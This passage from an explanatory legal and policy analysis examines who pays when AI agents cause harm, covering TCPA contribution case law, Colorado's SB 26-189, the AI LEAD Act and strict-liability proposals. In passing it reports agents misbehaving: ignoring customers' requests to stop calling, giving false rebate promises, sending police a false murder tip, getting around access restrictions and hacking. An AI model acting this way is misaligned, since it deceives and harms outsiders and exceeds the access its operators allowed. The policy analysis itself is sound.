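The experiment provides no evidence for a split such as 60–30–10, because the researchers treated the deployer and the model's developer as one party, reasoning that two corporations can divide the risk between them by contract or in a settlement. That works when both can pay. In act (c), the seller cannot, so under several liability the amount the partner recovers depends on how fault is divided between the companies.

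### Whether a company that pays for unlawful calls can recover a share

The 600 unwanted calls in act (a) follow different rules, because a claim under the TCPA does not depend on fault. In *Golan v. Veritas Entertainment* (2017), a federal case in Missouri, a contractor had phoned more than three million people in a week with a recorded message promoting a film. The defendants, who included the film's owner and its marketers, asked the judge to divide any damages by fault. In a passage that the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces, he refused because federal courts had routinely held TCPA defendants jointly and severally liable. He called the one ruling that had divided damages by culpability an "anomaly".

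The customers in act (a) could therefore collect the whole $300,000 from any company legally liable for the calls, though that will usually be only the seller. The Constitution limits the total. In the same litigation, under the name *Golan v. FreeEats.com*, the trial judge cut the award from $500 to $10 per call, and the Eighth Circuit agreed that the original $1.6 billion was unconstitutional. A court is much less likely to find $300,000 for 600 calls unconstitutional.

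The seller might then try to recover money from the provider or the platform by claiming contribution or non-contractual indemnity, which shifts the whole loss to the company whose wrongful act made the payer liable. Federal judges have mostly rejected both kinds of claim.

The reasoning is clearest in *Lemieux v. Lender Processing Center* (2018), from the US District Court for the Southern District of California. Hightechlending, a mortgage company, had settled with a man who received an unwanted call. It blamed two marketing firms that had found customers for it by phone, and it wanted them to pay. The judge held that federal law governs such claims, so the right to contribution or indemnity had to come from Congress or from the courts' limited power to make federal common law. She found neither source:

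- The TCPA and its legislative history do not mention the right, and Congress had set out a detailed list of remedies.
- Congress allowed triple damages, which suggests that it did not mean to soften the blow for violators.
- Courts make federal common law mainly to protect "uniquely federal interests", such as disputes between states, and unwanted calls raise none.

Hightechlending replied that sellers and marketers can both be liable for the same call. The judge answered that this determines whom the victim can sue, not whether one defendant can recover from another. She acknowledged that the true violator might escape liability, but did not think a court could fix that.

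This line of cases rests partly on a 1981 antitrust decision, *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials*. A concrete company accused of price-fixing wanted its alleged co-conspirators to share any damages, but the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a right to contribution. The Court noted that the common law traditionally gave wrongdoers no such right against each other. Many states have since abandoned that rule for negligence, but it largely survives for TCPA damages.

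A contract can change the result. In *Desai v. ADT Security Services* (2012), the security company ADT was sued over recorded calls promoting its products. ADT had hired Elephant Group, which hired Paramount Media Group, which hired EMI, the alleged caller. Judge Elaine Bucklo followed her earlier decision in *Garrett v. Ragle Dental Laboratory* and dismissed ADT's non-contractual claims against Elephant Group, but she let ADT pursue a claim under an indemnity clause that covered negligence by Elephant Group and its affiliates. Manatt's *Lead Generator Must Indemnify TCPA Defendant* reports that another federal court in Illinois later ordered a call company to honour its indemnity.

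Judges have disagreed about the non-contractual claims. In April 2024, in *Rapp v. Integrity Marketing Group*, a federal judge in Indiana let a seminar speaker seek contribution and indemnity from an insurance agency for unwanted calls advertising the seminar. She applied Indiana law without discussing whether federal law should govern. The agency had argued mainly that it was not responsible for the calls, so the decision is a weak precedent. Severson & Werson had already described the issue as "somewhat unsettled" in a 2020 note on another Indiana case, in which the judge refused an indemnity claim.

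#### Suing the supplier for its own carelessness

A seller might avoid these obstacles by suing its supplier for negligence instead. Juicy's Vapor Lounge, a shop, tried this after a customer sued it over marketing texts it had sent through EyeRate, a messaging platform with which it apparently had no contract. In September 2023, a federal court in Kansas held that EyeRate owed the shop no duty of care, according to National Law Review's *JUICY*. The shop had uploaded the customer's number itself, and EyeRate could not have foreseen that the shop would ignore the law.

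The solar seller has a better argument, because its customers' requests to stop were lost through a fault in the provider's model, not because the seller disregarded the rules. But its loss is purely financial, and a court might treat the claim as one for contribution even if the seller calls it something else.

A recent case resembles act (a) more closely. Nathan Gaines texted "stop" to the water-filter seller Berkey in July 2025 and says he received two more marketing texts over the next six weeks. When he sued, Berkey brought claims against its messaging vendor, Podium, for breach of contract, negligence and indemnity. In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed Podium from the case without deciding whether it had to pay, as TCPAWorld's *NOT AT HOME IN CALIFORNIA* (2026) reports. Berkey had not shown enough of a link between Podium, which is based in Utah, and California. Podium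 presented evidence that Berkey chose the recipients and the wording, and Berkey did not rebut it. Berkey also missed a required filing, which the judge treated as a separate reason to rule against it. For now, Berkey faces Gaines's suit alone, though it may still be able to sue Podium in Utah.

The solar seller could recover much less from the provider under telemarketing law than under negligence law. If a jury could divide the $300,000 as it divided the loss in act (c), the provider's 30% share would be $90,000. Under the majority view of the TCPA, the seller can recover only through its contract, and terms like Anthropic's limit that recovery to $24,000. Who bears the loss therefore depends more on which company the customers sue than on each company's share of the blame. If a court treated the provider as a caller too, and the customers collected everything from it, the provider could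 not claim contribution from the seller either.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has passed a law that divides fault between the developer and the deployer of an AI system. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) became law on 14 May. It replaces the state's earlier AI act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its liability rules apply when someone sues under state anti-discrimination law over a "consequential decision" that automated technology materially influenced. Such decisions concern access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care or essential public services.

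In those lawsuits, courts must divide responsibility among developers and deployers according to their relative fault. The section is headed "no joint and several liability", but its text says only that the section does not create such liability and leaves existing law alone. A victim who can already collect full damages from one company may therefore still be able to. The act also does not let a court assign part of the liability to the victim unless existing law already allows it.

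A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the technology in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". The law firm Cozen O'Connor therefore advises developers to state the intended uses clearly in their documentation. Because this protection depends on how the deployer used the system, a developer cannot rely on it if a lender uses a credit model exactly as the manual describes and the model discriminates in a way nobody expected.

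The act also voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer against liability for its own part in such discrimination. A deployer's promise to cover all of a developer's losses would fail where the developer's own conduct contributed. The act makes an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in an unintended way, but only if the developer met its documentation duties. These include disclosing known limitations and telling deployers about important updates. Companies may still insure against the liability.

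None of this would affect acts (a) to (c), which involve no discrimination. The statute also excludes advertising, marketing and routine scheduling from its definition of consequential decisions. It also excludes chat systems if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. A business that phones people to sell solar panels or confirm appointments is therefore outside the statute.

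The seller could come under the act by letting the agent decide which customers qualify for a loan to buy the panels. If the agent rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, they could sue under existing anti-discrimination law, and the court would have to weigh the seller's fault against any developer's. The model provider might not count as a developer. The act covers the maker of a component only if the component was meant for such decisions, and exempts a maker that did not actually know about its use in the system. The act applies much more clearly to hiring software such as Workday's than to a general-purpose model.

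Courts could still strike down some or all of Colorado's SB 26-189. The act passed while federal courts were reviewing the constitutional limits on state regulation of AI (PPC Land, *Colorado passes SB 26-189*, 2026).

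## Proposals to change who pays

Colorado's act divides responsibility between developers and deployers only in discrimination cases. Most other proposals would apply more broadly, but they are still bills, drafts or academic arguments. They differ on which company should pay and whether it should pay even if it was careful. Economists studied both questions long before AI agents existed.

### The cheapest way to avoid a loss

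The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and the precautions against them. One way to do this is to make whoever can avoid a loss most cheaply pay for it. Defenders of providers' contracts rely on the same principle.

Suppose a provider supplies its model to 1,000 companies that run calling agents, and each agent causes outsiders an average of $10,000 of harm a year. The provider can cut the harm by 40% with a fix that costs $1 million a year. Each deployer can halve whatever harm remains with a filter that costs $1,000 a year.

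| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Provider's fix | $1 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| Deployers' filters | $1 million | $5 million | $6 million |
| Both | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |

The filters prevent more harm than the fix for the same money, so the deployers are the cheapest avoiders. But the best result needs both precautions, and a rule that puts the whole loss on one side gives the other side no reason to take any. If every company does whatever costs it least, the results are:

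| Who bears the harm | Fix? | Filters? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victims | No | No | $10 million |
| Deployers | No | Yes | $6 million |
| Provider | Yes | No | $7 million |
| Whoever was negligent, if courts judge perfectly | Yes | Yes | $5 million |
| Provider 60%, deployers 40%, regardless of fault | Yes | Yes | $5 million |

A deployer that bears the whole $10,000 loss from its agent will pay $1,000 to save $5,000, but the provider bears none of the loss and so has no financial reason to spend its $1 million. In theory, a negligence rule produces the best result if courts apply the Hand formula perfectly. To do that, they would need to know what each precaution cost and how much harm it would have prevented, which is hard to establish for a model update.

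A fixed split avoids those questions, but only some percentages lead both the provider and the deployers to take precautions. Once the filters are in place, the fix prevents another $2 million of harm, so the provider makes the fix only if it bears more than half of the loss. Once the fix is in place, each filter prevents $3,000 of harm, so a deployer buys one only if it bears more than a third. The provider's share must therefore be between 50% and 67%. The 30% the jury assigned to the provider in act (c) would be too little, unless juries gave a larger share to providers that skip a worthwhile fix.

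### When prices and contracts correct the rule

Companies that deal with each other can sometimes reach the $5 million result even under the wrong rule. If the deployers bear all the harm and have installed filters, the fix would save each of them $2,000 a year and cost the provider $1,000 per customer. Both sides gain if the provider makes the fix and raises its price by an amount between those figures. If the provider bears all the harm, each filter saves it $3,000 and costs the deployer $1,000, so the provider can require filters in its terms of use or offer a discount to customers who install one.

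Dividing liability by contract works only if the provider and deployer can each check what the other has done. A deployer can't see inside the model and would be foolish to pay extra for a fix that may not exist, so the provider would have to back its promise with an audit or a warranty. Standard terms such as Anthropic's promise almost nothing about quality. Contracts also can't help when the victims are not parties to them, because a homeowner can't bargain in advance with every company that might phone.

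### How much calling, and who can afford the damages

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, pointed out in 1980 that liability affects how much of something a company does as well as how carefully it does it. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing for the harm that still happens. Suppose that with both precautions in place, each agent causes $3,000 of harm a year. A deployer that earns $3,500 a year from its agent and pays $1,000 for the filter makes $2,500, so it keeps using the agent even though outsiders lose $3,000. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm, so it would lose $500 a year and stop.

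Strict liability can also stop calls that are worth making. If the deployer is a clinic whose reminders save its patients $2,000 a year in missed appointments, the calls do more good than harm, but the clinic can't easily charge patients for that benefit. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, since it lets a court consider benefits that the company does not collect.

Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when a company can't afford the damages. The solar seller's $2,000 restriction on its agent's access was worth $4,000 because it cut the risk of a $200,000 loss by two percentage points. But a seller with only $40,000 can't lose more than that, so the restriction saves it 2% × $40,000 = $800. That is less than the restriction costs, so the seller skips it even under strict liability. Compulsory insurance can restore the incentive if insurers charge careful companies less.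 *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on AI and US insurance markets, recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications.

### The AI LEAD Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) would write much of product liability law into a federal statute for AI. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. On 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced".

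The act would make the developer of an AI system liable if the victim proves any of the following:

- The developer was careless in designing the system, which includes training and testing it.
- It was careless in its instructions or warnings.
- The system did not match an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it. Here the developer is liable even if it took "all possible care".

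The definition of harm includes financial injury. This is a large change because product liability normally does not cover losses like those in acts (b) and (c).

The definition of design also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a provider could not defend itself by saying that nobody designed the behaviour. But victims would still have trouble winning claims over unforeseen conduct. A claim of careless design normally requires them to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and a claim of inadequate warning normally requires them to show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

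The strict claim appears to contain neither requirement. However, the clause on alternative designs cites the paragraph on carelessness but applies to products that are "unreasonably dangerous", which is the language of the strict claim. Providers would argue that victims must show an alternative design for both claims. If they are right, the bill would impose much less strict liability.

#### Two cases in which a deployer answers as a developer

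A deployer is liable on the same terms as a developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. A substantial modification is a deliberate change to what the system is for or how it works that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. Changes that only reduce risk do not count, nor does any use that the developer intended.

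Now suppose a solar company buys a finished calling agent and uses it exactly as the vendor intended. Who pays depends on the vendor:

| Situation | Who pays under the act |
|---|---|
| The victim proves a claim, and the vendor is in court and can pay | The vendor; the judge must dismiss the deployer if it asks |
| The victim proves a claim, but the vendor is insolvent or out of the court's reach | The deployer, in the vendor's place |
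| The victim cannot prove any of the four claims | Nobody |

A deployer held liable in the vendor's place may demand reimbursement from the vendor, including legal fees. This right has some value against a foreign vendor with assets, but little against a bankrupt one. The rule protects victims at the expense of a deployer that did nothing wrong, and gives deployers a strong reason to check a vendor's finances before evaluating its product.

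Victims who cannot prove a claim under the act may still sue the deployer under existing law. The act overrides state law only where the two conflict, and lets states protect victims more strongly. The deployer's protection under the act covers only violations of the act's section on developers, so a deployer's argument that a state negligence claim conflicts with that protection would look weak.

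The solar seller in the worked case is in a different position because it built its agent. A "developer" includes anyone who designs or produces an AI system for their own commercial use, so the seller is the developer of the agent and the provider is the developer of the model. Even so, the strict claim probably would not apply to the seller, because that claim depends on the system's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and the seller never sold or distributed its agent. The customers would then have to prove that the seller was careless.

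For ready-made agents, the act comes close to the rule that makes the provider liable for all the harm. In the example, that rule produced the fix but no filters. A developer could correct this by stating that the intended use of its system includes a filter. A deployer that knowingly used the system without one would then risk being held liable for misuse.

#### Limits on waivers

Under the act, a developer's contract with a deployer could not waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm that the system causes. Compulsory arbitration would probably be barred, and a limit of $24,000 on a loss of $300,000 might be too. But removing the limit would help the solar seller only if it had a claim. The act does not expressly bar a customer from promising to indemnify its provider, whereas Colorado's act voids some of these promises.

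The act would apply to every lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this bill and another from Hawley would set back American AI and the economy.

### The case for strict liability

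Some lawyers think the AI LEAD Act leaves victims with too much to prove. The main US hacking law, for instance, requires intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The partner in act (c) has almost no one to hold liable. It can still sue for negligence, but has to overcome the restrictions on claims for financial loss.

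In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) wants AI companies to be liable both for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In an earlier Noema essay, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he compared building frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. Courts already apply strict liability to both activities because they remain dangerous even when people take care.

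#### Ultrahazardous activities

Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, builds on the same doctrine in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He starts from what AI companies themselves say, which is that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails will never be perfect. He argues that if a serious risk remains however careful everyone is, the activity is ultrahazardous and the company should be strictly liable. Judges and juries would then no longer have to study the latest research to decide what a reasonable AI company would have done.

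Porcaro suggests holding the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it jointly and severally liable. In act (c), the partner could then collect its $200,000 from either the provider, which runs the model on its own servers, or the seller. For an open-weight model, the host might be a cloud company that had no part in training it.

He admits that the argument is not a "slam-dunk", because the doctrine traditionally concerns injuries and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also excludes activities in common use, which is why driving a car is not ultrahazardous although it kills many people. Using an AI agent to phone customers looks more like driving than blasting. Testing an experimental model's ability to hack, as OpenAI was doing before its agents reached Hugging Face, fits the doctrine much better.

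#### Damages for disasters that almost happened

Strict liability alone does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible, because a company that would already lose everything has nothing more to lose if the disaster is even worse. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, proposes that courts collect some of the damages earlier. If a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

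Suppose a provider worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

- Average harm: $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million a year
- Average amount the provider would pay: $50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million a year
- Shortfall: $95 million a year

If a near miss that reveals this risk happens on average once in 100 years, the court would have to add $9.5 billion to the damages to make up the shortfall.

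The calculation is sound, but courts would find it very hard to use. Nobody knows the probability of such a disaster to within a factor of ten, and the award is proportional to that probability. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court indicated that awards well above nine times the compensation will seldom be lawful. If the near miss had cost its victim $200,000, an extra $9.5 billion would be 47,500 times the compensation.

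### The case against

Law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers, but he told Axios that negligence can push AI companies toward stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. In the same article, Anat Lior said frontier labs are often the best placed to bear primary responsibility, but wanted hosts and deployers to share it when their choices contribute to the harm. Her position roughly matches the numerical example, in which the provider's ideal share was more than half but less than the whole.

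#### Small firms and open models

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, fears that liability rules that differ by state would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes this view and argues against it. Frazier also thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming.

Strict liability would put small developers at a cost disadvantage, even if the same rule applied everywhere. In the example, the large provider spreads its $1 million fix over 1,000 customers. With filters installed, it pays $1,000 per customer for the fix and $3,000 for the remaining harm, or $4,000 in total. A rival with 20 customers would have to spend $50,000 per customer on the same fix, so it skips the fix and pays $5,000 per customer for the harm. It must then charge $1,000 more than the large provider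 to cover the difference. Supporters of strict liability can reply that the small provider's model causes more harm per customer, and that today's rules keep its price lower by leaving victims to bear the cost of that harm.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that the rule could curtail open-source AI. The maker of an open-weight model can't repair downloaded copies or see how people use them, and it earns nothing from most of them. The AI LEAD Act would spare a developer from strict liability when a substantial modification is the sole cause of the harm, but the maker could still be strictly liable if a weakness in the original model had contributed.

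Some people would welcome fewer open releases. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, which compete with OpenAI's own.

Kahn also warns that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. The numerical example suggests why, since a provider that must pay for every mistake wants a filter on every agent. If it can't check that its customers have installed one, it may prefer to sell solar panels by phone itself, or at least to run the calls.

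#### Whether liability makes companies look away

Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own models, even though society relies heavily on them to discover those dangers. The objection applies to negligence as well as strict liability. He therefore considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and doubts that any change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem.

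Under negligence, a provider that searches for and finds an obscure fault must either fix it or explain to a jury why it did not. A provider that never looks may escape liability if a reasonable company would not have looked either. Strict liability partly corrects this incentive not to look, because the provider pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the fault. A cheap investigation that prevents $4 million of harm therefore saves it money. But the provider would still have a reason to keep the results private, because a published finding can support punitive damages against a company that knew about a fault and did nothing.

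Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to make sure that developers investigate and reduce the risks before anything goes wrong. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would do something similar. According to Steptoe, very large frontier developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess, at least every six months, how they reduce catastrophic risks. The government could fine a developer or restrict a model. These measures may prevent harm, but they do not compensate anyone.

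### Immunity for careful developers, and funds for victims

A safe harbour gives a developer immunity from lawsuits in exchange for accepting outside audits and disclosing how it works. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this reward for openness the carrot, in contrast to the stick of liability.

Conditional immunity can give good results if the conditions are right. In the numerical example, suppose the provider gets immunity only if an auditor confirms that it has made the fix, and the deployers stay liable for the remaining harm. Both precautions are then in place, and the total cost is $5 million. If the conditions require only paperwork, the provider gets immunity without making the fix, and the total cost is $6 million. The result depends on whether the people who write the conditions know which precautions work, and they need to keep updating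 the conditions as models change.

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, a 2025 bill from the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis, would give some AI developers a safe harbour from liability. PYMNTS reports that the protection applies only when licensed professionals use the developer's product, so a doctor's diagnostic tool might qualify but the solar agent would not. The bill would also stop states from making their own liability rules for such uses.

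ARI's third approach, the net, replaces lawsuits with a compensation fund that pays victims without asking who was at fault. It would help the partner in act (c), which otherwise faces years of argument over duty and causation. Its weakness is that an equal levy gives companies little financial reason to prevent harm. If the fix is in place but nobody has a filter, the fund must raise $6 million, or $6,000 from each of 1,000 deployers. A deployer that spends $1,000 on a filter prevents $3,000 of harm but lowers its own levy by only $3. The fund would have to charge careful companies less, which means finding out who is careful, much as an insurer does.

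### The White House and the Senate

The Trump administration says it wants liability instead of new rules. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

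Existing law often doesn't make the creators liable. In the solar case, the deployer would bear most of the cost of acts (a) and (b), and the victim may bear the cost of (c). Bessent's statement describes something close to strict liability for developers, which would require a new statute or a considerable shift in the courts' position.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House on 29 September. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a moral obligation does not give victims a right to sue.

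The administration went further on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report such incidents and fix any harm. Kahn describes this as the closest the administration had come to ordering the labs to do anything. The instruction resembles a duty to compensate, except that the government would enforce it instead of the victims.

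#### The Senate hearing and the bills of autumn 2026

Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" agents on 30 September and proposed the principle "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Taken literally, that is strict liability. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also thought that state tort law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support some cases.

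Hawley's own bill would require more than damage for liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he has put forward with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call describes the standard as reckless design for AI companies and reckless deployment for users, while Stanciuc describes it as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

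The difference between those descriptions matters for unforeseen conduct because a reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a company can fail to set reasonable limits because it didn't think hard enough. If recklessness is the test, the partner in act (c) recovers nothing from a seller or provider that never imagined the theft. It might recover from a provider whose own tests had shown the model getting around access restrictions.

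In the House of Representatives, Trahan released a draft in October that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. It is the closest of the autumn proposals to what Ohm and Weil want.

Hawley is at odds with much of his party. At the hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China, while Democrats mostly asked for mandatory safety standards. The split resembles the European Parliament's dispute over the abandoned AI Liability Directive, except that opponents of new rules in Washington praise liability.

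### Which proposals would reach a calling agent

Much of this debate is about attacks on hospitals and banks. A company that uses an AI agent to sell solar panels needs to know which of the proposals would also affect a bad sales call:

| Proposal | Ordinary calling agent | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, including money that individuals lose | Yes |
| Trahan's draft | Yes, if it covers ordinary financial losses | Yes |
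| AI Agent Accountability Act | Only if the agent hacks something | Yes, for hacking |
| Ultrahazardous-activity rule | Unlikely | Yes, especially for physical harm |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Rarely | Yes |
| RISE Act | Only when a licensed professional uses the product | Same limit |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, through audits, fines and orders |

The AI LEAD Act would most help the 40 customers in act (b) by letting them sue the model provider in federal court for the money they lost. They would have to show that the false rebate resulted from a defect or carelessness in the model's design. The provider would also argue that a sales promise is speech, citing the bill's opening findings that it sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech".

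The partner in act (c) might get less from the AI LEAD Act than its sponsors seem to intend. The relevant sections have "harm to business or consumer" in their headings, and a claimant can be any person, including a company. But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, has the same list. A court could therefore find that the partner's $200,000 loss is a kind of harm the AI LEAD Act covers, but that the partner has no right to sue for it. Congress could fix this by changing "individual" to "person".

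For act (a), the most relevant bills are much less ambitious. The QUIET Act would require callers to disclose AI in robocalls and would raise the penalties for some AI impersonation. The Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act would require disclosure when AI emulates a human in a call or text. Steptoe listed both as introduced in August 2026. Neither would have stopped the agent from phoning 600 people who had told it not to, although those people would have known sooner that the caller was an AI.

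The seller is left paying the $300,000 mainly because a company that pays damages under the TCPA usually can't recover a share from anyone else unless a contract allows it. None of these proposals would change that rule, but Congress could do so by adding one sentence to the TCPA. The provider could then owe a share of the damages for losing the requests to stop, and would have a reason to test for that fault before the next update.
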